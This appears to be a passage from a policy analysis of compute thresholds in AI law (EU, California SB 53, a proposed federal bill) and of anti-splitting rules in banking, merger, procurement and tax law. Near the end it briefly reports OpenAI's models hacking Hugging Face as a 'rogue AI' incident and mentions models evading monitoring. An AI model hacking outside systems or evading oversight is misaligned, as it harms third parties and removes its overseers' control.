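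According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. This requirement would have had little effect at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million at the price they use. But if computing became ten times cheaper, $10 million would buy 10^26 operations, and the cost requirement would set the effective threshold.

The bill did not expressly address a series of fine-tunings, but its wording supports adding their compute together. It defined "covered model derivative" to include a copy of a covered model "fine-tuned using a quantity of computing power not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations. If a company fine-tunes a copy twice, using 2 × 10^25 operations each time, the total is 4 × 10^25 and the copy no longer fits that description.

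The bill also covered smaller modifications. The committee's version required the original developer to implement reasonable safeguards to stop both its model and the associated derivatives from causing critical harm. This made someone responsible for every small modification, but it also meant that a developer had to answer for changes other companies might make to its published weights.

SB 53, the law California enacted instead, has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute a developer later spends on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" to that of the original training run, so one developer's successive steps count together. Because the law doesn't define "material", a developer might argue that each of twenty small steps was immaterial, even though together they were material. This argument is difficult to make for fine-tuning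 and reinforcement learning, because the word "other" implies that both are material by nature. It is stronger for small rounds of continued pre-training.

On the narrower reading of SB 53's developer definition, only the compute that each person used counts, so a modifier also has its own allowance of 10^26 operations. In a tenfold version of the EU example, the original model takes 3 × 10^26 operations and each modification takes 0.9 × 10^26. The modifier's own total passes 10^26 at the second modification, which would probably make it a frontier developer. On the wider reading, it becomes one after the first modification.

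### The 15 per cent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule that expressly counts small modifications together. It would add fine-tuning compute to a model's total when, "in one instance or in the aggregate", it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Regulators would ignore fine-tuning below that level. The proposal is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is labelled as fine-tuning.

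They derive the figure from a scaling law. In their version, a model's loss *L* (its average error in predicting text) falls with training compute *C* as follows:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

They put the random variation in loss at about 1 per cent, so a developer needs a drop of about 2 per cent to be 95 per cent sure that a model has really improved. The compute needed to multiply the loss by 0.98 is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

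A developer therefore needs 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the use of the scaling law is doubtful. The law comes from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. It includes a floor, an amount of error that remains however much compute a developer uses, and an exponent of about 0.15 that describes only the error above the floor. If the error above the floor is a fifth of the total, a 2 per cent drop in total error is a 10 per cent drop in the part that compute can reduce, and achieving it takes about twice the compute. The smallest detectable improvement could therefore be far above 15 per cent. It is also a statistical threshold, and the smallest change researchers can measure need not be the smallest that matters for safety.

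One of their examples is wrong. They write that, with the line at 15 per cent, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15 per cent to 1.5 × 10^25 gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. A model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10^25 for a 15 per cent addition to bring it to 10^26. They may have confused the starting model's compute with the compute used for fine-tuning, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 per cent of 10^26.

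The mistake also affects their argument that the rule would be practical to enforce, which relies on fewer than ten developers having trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The argument still holds, because the correct starting point of 8.7 × 10^25 would have covered no more developers than that. Models do now cluster near the threshold. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training.

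Under the proposal, a small increase in fine-tuning can also determine whether any of it counts. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 14 per cent more, the total is 1.03 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning doesn't count, so the counted total stays below 10^26. At 16 per cent, all of the fine-tuning counts. Because the proposal adds successive rounds of fine-tuning together, a developer can use this allowance only once.

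### What loss and capability figures show

The larger problem with the 15 per cent figure is that it comes from pre-training, whereas much of the improvement between recent releases has come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 that can be used to compare the two.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data but objected that pre-training loss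 does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

His examples, as the Japanese news site article oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them, set loss beside a capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
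| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are comparable only within a company. The index resembles one from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was half the gap between those two models, with almost no change in loss. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points, more than the whole gap. By Epoch's own scores, that gain was about 18 points, from 128.8 to 146.8.

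The formula behind the 15 per cent proposal would miss nearly all of this. The difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 is 0.2 per cent, equivalent under the formula to about 1.5 per cent more compute. GPT-4.5's loss was 3 per cent below GPT-4o's, enough to pass the 2 per cent test, but it gained only 10 points, so a regulator who ranked these models by loss would wrongly place it above o3.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI notes that, over the same few months, developers also let models use more compute when answering and trained them to reason in text first, so some of the gain may have required little extra training. A similar loss is also what one would expect if two models shared a base model, but it doesn't prove that they do.

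Kaplan's comparison also leaves out how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so it can't show that any of these releases added less than a third, or less than 15 per cent. Other cases suggest that large gains can take relatively little compute. The later stages of DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 20 per cent of its total compute, or a quarter as much as everything before them. If another company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have exceeded the 15 per cent threshold but not the EU's threshold of a third.

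Some modifications that fall below both thresholds still improve a model's performance. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, that were fine-tuned with less than a tenth of the compute used in their original training. They describe the effect as significant, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a training method called UL2R, which can drastically improve performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. They regard such cases as exceptions, since fine-tuning usually refines abilities that a model already has. That was a fair summary of the evidence at the end of 2024, but the o1 and o3 figures make it a much less reliable basis for a rule.

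Adding successive steps together would therefore stop a company from staying under the threshold by splitting a large addition into small ones, but it wouldn't catch a single small addition that greatly changes what a model can do. A lower threshold would catch more of those, along with many modifications that hardly change a model's capabilities, such as training it on another language. Any threshold based only on added compute also gives companies a reason to favour the methods that gain the most capability per operation. Kaplan similarly objects that limits on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier kind of training. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

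The EU's one-third compute threshold is indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification had changed a model's capabilities significantly enough to make the modifier a provider. But the Commission would probably have to find the model on its own first, because a modification that small doesn't normally trigger the duty to notify.

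## Do developers split training to avoid thresholds, and would it pay?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer splitting its training to stay under a compute threshold, and for most developers it wouldn't be worthwhile. A developer far above a threshold would have to split training into too many pieces, and one just above it could more cheaply use slightly less compute. Models can also fall below a threshold because developers have learned to do more with less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

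### Why a case might not have surfaced

The absence of cases is weak evidence that no developer has split training to avoid a threshold. California's law has applied only since January 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

Outsiders can sometimes tell which base model a company started from, as users did with Cursor's Composer 2, but they rarely know how much compute each stage took, because developers treat those figures as trade secrets. The reason for a split would appear only in internal plans and messages. An employee could report it, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the California Legislature exempted their reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the public might never see one.

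Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of reducing risks. This was a prediction, and Cohere, as an AI developer, has an interest in how governments regulate it.

### Could the data show it?

If developers were holding models under a threshold, there should be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this pattern bunching and look for it in tax records. Epoch AI's public database of models, which includes estimates of their training compute, is the natural place to look for bunching below 10^25 or 10^26.

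Outside estimates of training compute are too rough for the test to work well. Suppose a hundred developers each trained one model and stopped at exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates are within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. Only about 13 of the hundred models would have estimates between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and about 44 would have estimates above the threshold, so the cluster would be almost invisible.

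Errors can be larger than that. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pre-train. In a reply to backslashN's post about Anthropic's disclosure, he considered a figure a quarter as large, which is below California's threshold. He now suspects that Anthropic used about half as many chips as he had thought and trained with 16-bit numbers, which those chips process about half as fast as the 8-bit numbers he had assumed.

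Even a clear cluster of models just under a threshold wouldn't prove that developers split their training, because they can also stay under it by training less. A model whose training was split might not appear in the cluster, because if the database added up all the stages, it would list the model above the threshold.

### What a developer would gain

In California, small developers have little reason to stay under the compute threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, those that meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, and the law sets no particular standards for its contents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, but one framework can cover many models, so a company that already has a model above the threshold saves little by keeping the next one below it. Fines are also modest, at up to $1 million per violation.

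The EU's threshold gives developers more to avoid. There are few public figures for what its duties cost, but the maximum fine gives some sense of the risk. A company with an annual turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover. If compliance cost that company €1 million (an invented figure), breaking the law to save the money would lose money on average if the chance of the maximum fine exceeded one in fifteen.

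A company that uses a lawful gap does not face the same risk, but it may not know whether the gap is lawful. For instance, the EU's guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes count together. A company that assumed that they do not could find out it was wrong only after the Commission opened a case.

### What splitting would cost

Since EU and California law add one company's stages together, a developer would have to involve another company or use distillation.

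Splitting a training run might add little to its computing cost, but the delay could cost more. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the hypothetical model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8.4 million to train, so if splitting the work wasted 5 per cent of the compute, the developer would lose about $420,000. If the chips could finish the whole run in a month but sat idle for another month while two companies arranged a handover, the idle time would cost a further $8.4 million. The developer would normally find other work for the chips, but it would still release its model a month late.

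Splitting training with another company also means giving up control. In the EU, the partner's training stays out of the developer's compute count only if the partner acts on its own behalf. The developer therefore can't direct the work, and the partner ends up with a copy of the weights and its own product.

A developer just above the threshold could more easily train on less data than split its training. Training the hypothetical model on about 17 per cent fewer tokens would bring it down to 10^25 FLOP and save $1.4 million. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the part of the model's error that compute can reduce would rise by about 3 per cent. Few developers would take on a partner and a legal risk to avoid that increase.

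For a developer at 10^27, training less is a poor option because getting under 10^25 would roughly double that part of the error, and splitting the model into a hundred pieces is hardly practical. The incentive to stay under the threshold is probably strongest for a developer at two to five times the threshold that has no other model above it. Distillation would suit such a developer better than a complicated partnership because it also produces a model that is cheaper to run.

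### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose job includes the safety of scaling up its models, posted the disclosure on X on 4 December 2026. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less compute than that. He acknowledged that publishing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was too important to keep secret.

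McCandlish clarified in a further post, which backslashN cites, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That makes it similar to California's count, though the two could still differ on less obvious items, such as the compute a larger model uses to generate training data.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement covers only released models. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the threshold. These are guesses based partly on Anthropic's apparent earnings from running its models and on its published loss curves.

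Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos 5. If so, California's law would very probably not count the compute used to train Mythos 5 toward Opus 4.8's total. This would be an ordinary commercial use of a large model, but it would show how a model's low total can depend on compute used for another model.

There is no sign that Anthropic split its training or tried to avoid a threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, which would cover more of its models.

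### How efficiency shrinks SB 53's reach

Efficiency gains alone could also take a model below the threshold. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. If he is right, Anthropic could train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and any further gain in efficiency would take it below California's threshold. Better rules for adding up compute across stages or affiliates would make no difference, because the count would already include all the compute used.

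When California passed SB 53, the law firm Orrick expected growing investment and advances in computing to push more models over the threshold, bringing in more developers than the legislature intended. Cheaper computing can bring smaller companies up to 10^26 operations at the same time as better algorithms let the leading companies build stronger models without reaching it.

A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer. If all its models are below that threshold, it has no duties under the law, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities.

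According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left July's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside the rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. Compute may not be the only reason, because under SB 53 losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

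California's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department stopped taking public comments at the start of June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, but it must also assess recent developments itself.

The California Department of Technology says it has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether other people can verify the answer. Compute meets the first criterion well because developers plan it in advance. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it meets the second less well, since outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

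Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's narrow scope, but argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps revising its definition of "frontier" as new companies become more capable.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called the 10^26 compute threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large AI developers. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals Anthropic has promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

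The draft bill described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Independent evaluators would check these models and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

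David Sacks objected the next day, writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he added on 30 November that big companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than smaller rivals, which would give them an advantage.

He has a point about fixed costs, and "eventually" is fair, because a run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million in 2024. His argument that leading models use about a hundred times more compute than the threshold is weaker. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, many of the models the proposed threshold is meant to cover exceed it by less than a factor of ten.

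McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He can't see their figures, but he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently, so a lower threshold may cover more of its models. Anthropic considers that reasonable. This is a good reply to the common suspicion that a company asking for regulation wants rules only for its rivals. It doesn't address Sacks's point about small firms, since Anthropic can afford to comply for ten models more easily than a start-up can for one. A revenue test like SB 53's would do more to protect start-ups, and it is compatible with Anthropic's stated focus on large developers.

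The effect on start-ups also depends on how the law treats modifications. If companies had to count the base model's compute after even light fine-tuning, Sacks's prediction would look plausible. If they had to count only the compute they used themselves, far fewer start-ups would reach 10^25, but sister companies could divide the training of one model. The draft's limits on harm resemble those in California's laws, and if its definitions of model and developer do too, it would clearly require compute to be added up across training stages but leave the problem of sister companies unresolved.

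Safety advocates have attacked the draft for being too weak. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would find it harder to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft would regulate more models than that bill, but less strictly. The FRONTIER Act, whose definition of a frontier model is close to SB 53's, would not cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

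The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, conceding that the wording was "not precise enough". Even if California's SB 53 survived, a federal threshold could change it, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions where they fit the law's purposes.

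Some critics question whether compute should decide which models the law covers. Cohere urged governments to consider other measures, instead of compute or alongside it, and pointed out that the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon performed worse than several much smaller ones. That comparison is about size, not training compute, but Cohere's broader argument that better data and methods can replace compute has held up. McCandlish partly agrees with the critics. He still regards compute as an important basis for AI development, but thinks regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

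Judging by Nesov's figures, compute is still somewhat useful as a filter. Even with a threefold gain in efficiency, a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would need about 10^26 operations, ten times the proposed federal threshold. Further gains would narrow that margin, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time it would cover more small developers with weaker models.

Duties that don't depend on compute would avoid this problem. Some could apply to companies of a certain size and others to everyone. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November, including baseline standards for all AI companies. If California adopted them in that form, a developer could not escape the standards by training its models with less than 10^26 operations.

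## How do other laws stop people from splitting things to stay under a threshold?

Other laws use two methods, aggregation rules and anti-avoidance clauses. An aggregation rule adds the pieces together whenever they meet set conditions, such as having the same buyer and seller within two years, whatever the reason for the split. These rules are easier to enforce because the facts they depend on are usually on record. Anti-avoidance clauses can cover arrangements that the drafters did not foresee, but an agency has to prove that someone meant to escape the rule. In American bank reporting, many prosecutions once failed because of the proof that courts required.

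### Cash payments and the proof of intent

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" that report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

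The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that casinos and banks had to report cash payments above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A jury found that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had split the money to get around it.

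The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the law punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting was itself illegal. The majority pointed out that people split cash for many reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and others might fear burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. The dissenting justices replied that a person who splits cash to avoid a bank's report already knows that the law regulates such payments.

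According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts to reopen theirs. Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring in September 1994, eight months after the ruling. Since then the government has had to prove only that the person meant to evade the report.

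A jury can infer that purpose from eight cheques just under the limit. The majority thought juries could also infer knowledge of illegality, but the dropped cases suggest that this was much harder, at least where the investigation had already closed.

The easier standard caused a different problem, because agents also seized money that people had obtained legally. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) summarises an audit by the US Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, which examined property seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in structuring cases. In 91 per cent of the 278 investigations where the auditors could trace the money, the owners had obtained it legally. Many were ordinary businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Agents mostly relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before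 asking the owner about it. In 54 cases the owner had a reasonable explanation, but in most of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had looked into it.

So in practice, agents judged people by the pattern of their transactions rather than their purpose, and the consequences remained severe. The IRS changed its policy in 2014, and Congress later wrote the change into law in the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime, as Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* explains.

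### Adding the pieces without asking why

Bank reporting also has an aggregation rule, set out in the eCFR's *Aggregation*. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its domestic branches count as one bank. The rule seems to have worked on the Ratzlafs. At some banks the couple asked for two cheques, one each, but cancelled the purchase when staff told them that a report would be necessary. They succeeded only by going to different banks, none of which could see the whole amount. The criminal offence covers splitting across banks, which the aggregation rule misses.

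Merger law combines pieces that are much further apart in time. In the EU, companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their sales are large enough. One of the main tests requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €250 million. When a buyer takes over only part of a business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side, so the two companies could stay under the threshold by transferring the business in instalments. Article 5(2) of the Council of the European Union's *EC Merger Regulation* (2004) prevents this by treating two or more transactions between the same parties within two years as one when calculating sales, as The Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains.

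Suppose a group sells a division to one buyer in two halves, fourteen months apart, and each half has €150 million in EU revenue. The second sale brings the total to €300 million, so the companies have to notify the Commission, whether or not they planned both sales from the start. If the second sale came after thirty months, the Commission could not use this rule and would have to show that the two sales were really one deal.

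American merger law has a shorter look-back period for purchases of assets, such as factories or equipment. Under the rule in LegalFix's *Section 801.13*, a buyer that agrees to acquire assets must check whether it made a similar agreement with the same seller in the previous 180 days. A second purchase four months after the first is therefore counted with it, but one eight months later normally isn't.

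A fixed calendar period is weaker against splitting than one that runs back from each transaction. The Supreme Court's opinion in Ratzlaf mentions an example from gift tax. At the time, a person could give someone $10,000 each calendar year without reporting it, and many people gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. A rule that looked back twelve months from each gift would have added the two together.

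A longer period catches more people who space out their transactions to avoid the threshold, but also more unrelated transactions. That is tolerable in merger law, where companies with an innocent pair of deals have to file and wait. It would be much less tolerable if people could go to prison or lose the money, which is a good reason to keep a test of purpose for crimes.

### Which companies count as one?

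Companies can evade a threshold by splitting a purchase between two firms if the rule counts each firm separately. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the American law on notifying mergers, prevents this by grouping companies under their "ultimate parent entity", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines as an entity that no other entity controls. If company A owns all of B, and B owns 75 per cent of C, then A is the ultimate parent, and all three count as one "person". If P and Q each own half of R, both are ultimate parents and R belongs to both groups. A half-owned venture is therefore still counted, whereas it might not be under the definition of an affiliate in California's SB 53.

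The test is easy to apply because ownership is on record, but companies can also easily structure deals to avoid it. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, describes how the British construction company Beazer bought into Koppers, an American one, in 1987. Beazer first bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold, and then formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which each partner held less than half. The partnership had no ultimate parent and, because it was new, no balance sheet that would have made it large enough to have to file. The partnership bought more Koppers shares, and in 1989 Beazer bought out the two institutions on terms agreed in advance.

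The government sued Beazer in 1992 under the anti-avoidance rule, and the company settled for $760,000. The buyout agreed in advance was probably the most damaging fact, because it showed that the institutions were holding shares for Beazer. HSF Kramer argues that a similar structure would be lawful without a prearranged buyout. If two companies each own 49 per cent of a venture and an unrelated investor really keeps the other 2 per cent, the venture has no ultimate parent, either on paper or in substance.

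EU procurement law bases its test on who makes the purchasing decisions rather than on ownership. Public bodies must open contracts above certain values to bidders from across the EU. Under Article 5 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a body with several operational units has to add up what all of them are buying. A unit can estimate its purchases separately only if it is independently responsible for its procurement. This test is better suited to joint projects than an ownership test, because what matters there is who decides, but a regulator needs more than a list of shareholders to apply it.

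### When the aggregation rule misses a split

The US anti-avoidance rule for mergers requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act, and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010) includes an example of how the rule works alongside the aggregation rules. A company wants to sell its twenty hardware shops, each separately incorporated, to one buyer. The two companies sign five contracts, each selling four shops for $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. The total is $60 million, above the basic threshold of $50 million (which the FTC adjusts over time).

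The ordinary aggregation rules don't combine the five contracts in this sale. According to the Federal Trade Commission's overview of those rules, a current purchase is never combined with controlling interests the buyer has already acquired from the same seller. The seller transfers each group of shops before the next contract closes, so each contract is counted separately. The anti-avoidance rule instead treats all five as one sale.

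In the best-known recent case, companies split a purchase to save time more than to stay under a size limit. In March 2016 Toshiba, a Japanese company in financial trouble, agreed to sell its medical equipment business to Canon and wanted the money before its financial year ended that month. A merger review would have taken too long. According to the Federal Trade Commission, a newly created company bought all the voting shares in the business for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to acquire the voting shares later. Neither purchase required a filing on its own. Canon exercised the options in December, after the merger review.

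The agencies argued that Canon had really bought the business in March, since it had paid the full price and would bear any gain or loss. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019, three years after the deal, for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price. The Beazer case took five years from the first share purchases. Cases based on purpose are slow and rare, and HSF Kramer calls enforcement of the rule "sporadic".

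An anti-avoidance clause also can't extend a law to something the law doesn't cover. The FTC's staff explain that a company may deliberately buy just less than the reporting threshold, because it has actually bought less and the deal's substance matches its form. But it can't buy the whole amount in pieces and claim that only one piece counts.

Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, shows why this limit matters. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, president and core engineers. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for these purposes, and hiring people requires no filing. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the companies had structured the deal to avoid review.

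HSF Kramer replies that nothing was hidden, since Nvidia used no agent, the structure did not change afterwards, and Groq stayed in business and remained free to license its technology to others. The firm is probably right under the current rules. If the deal ought to face review, the problem is how the law defines an acquisition, much as distillation depends on what a compute count leaves out. The agencies would have to change that definition, because the anti-avoidance rule applies to a larger deal that has been split up, and there was none here.

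### What counts as a good reason?

Almost every split has some business explanation, so a law needs to say which explanations are acceptable. The FTC's staff ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying a merger filing. Toshiba's wish to escape bankruptcy was legitimate, but it was no defence because the benefit came from getting paid before the review. Companies that choose a structure for an unrelated tax saving have done nothing wrong if it also happens to avoid a filing.

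HSF Kramer objects that the question can't be that simple, since companies may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold solely to avoid filing. But the staff's approach already allows for this, because they look at the deal's substance as well as its purpose. The two positions are closer than the firm suggests, and differ mainly on how suspicious an agency should be when a structure has real economic effects.

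A blanket exemption for a particular type of transaction can itself become a way to avoid the rules, even if it looks simpler. In 2003, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff advised that special dividends could never be avoidance devices. The FTC's merger office has since withdrawn that advice and now considers the transaction as a whole.

The text of EU procurement law bars a public body from choosing a way of estimating a contract's value with the *intention* of escaping the rules. It also bars the body from subdividing a contract with the *effect* of escaping them, unless objective reasons justify the division. The second rule is more useful to a regulator, who needs to show only that the pieces belong together and would exceed the threshold as a whole. The public body then has to justify the division.

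The Court of Justice applied a similar approach under the previous directive in Commission v Germany (C-574/10, 2012). The municipality of Niedernhausen was renovating a public hall in stages to spread the cost over several budgets. It hired an engineering firm to plan the work under several contracts, each below the threshold. The Court held that the contracts had a single economic and technical function and that their values had to be added together, even though the municipality had a real budgetary reason for staging the work.

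The directive also has a rule for contracts that a public body renews regularly. The body can add up the value of similar contracts from the previous twelve months or estimate the value of those in the next twelve. This rule covers a series of small purchases that aren't part of a common project.

### How tax law joins separate steps

Without an anti-avoidance rule, splitting is often lawful. The opinion in Ratzlaf cites an 1873 case about a two-cent tax on bank cheques of $20 or more. The Supreme Court said in that case that a person who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques avoided the tax legally, even though the government lost revenue.

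American courts later developed the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them tax formally separate steps as one transaction. They use three tests. The first is whether the parties had a binding commitment to take the later step when they took the first. The second is whether they intended all the steps from the outset to reach a particular result. The third is whether the first step would have been pointless without the others.

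The binding-commitment test gives the clearest results but is the easiest to avoid. In Commissioner v. Gordon (1968), a telephone company had passed about 57 per cent of a new company's shares to its own shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The taxpayers wanted the two steps counted together because a tax exemption applied only if the telephone company distributed at least 80 per cent. The Supreme Court refused because the company had made no binding commitment in 1961 to distribute the rest. By the same reasoning, a taxpayer who wants two steps treated separately can avoid committing to the second, so the intention and interdependence tests are also necessary.

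Article 6 of the EU's Directive 2016/1164, on corporate tax avoidance, is a general anti-abuse rule. Tax authorities must ignore an arrangement, which may consist of several steps, if three conditions hold:

- Obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes.
- The advantage defeats the object or purpose of the tax law.
- The arrangement is not genuine, meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

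The words "one of the main purposes" make it harder for a company to escape the rule by pointing to a second motive. The last condition protects a company whose arrangement makes commercial sense even though it also saves tax. The rule has no look-back period, so an authority can link steps years apart, but only if it can show how they fit together.

### Splitting that nobody planned

Environmental law shows that small projects can add up to a large effect even if nobody meant to avoid a threshold. EU countries must assess projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects, and for many types of project they may set size thresholds. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the European Court of Justice heard a case against the Irish government over how it had set its thresholds.

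The European Court of Justice found that if a country ignores the cumulative effect of projects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. For example, if a country assesses peat extraction only above 50 hectares, four companies could each dig up 40 hectares of the same bog, and nobody would assess the loss of 160 hectares. The damage would be the same whether or not the companies had coordinated.

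The ruling required the legislature to design a threshold that developers can't avoid by splitting projects. This avoids arguments about motives, but enforcement then depends on someone deciding which projects belong together. Ireland changed its law after the judgment, but the European Commission later took the country back to the Court for failing to comply with the assessment rules, including those for peat extraction.

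### Platforms that divide their services

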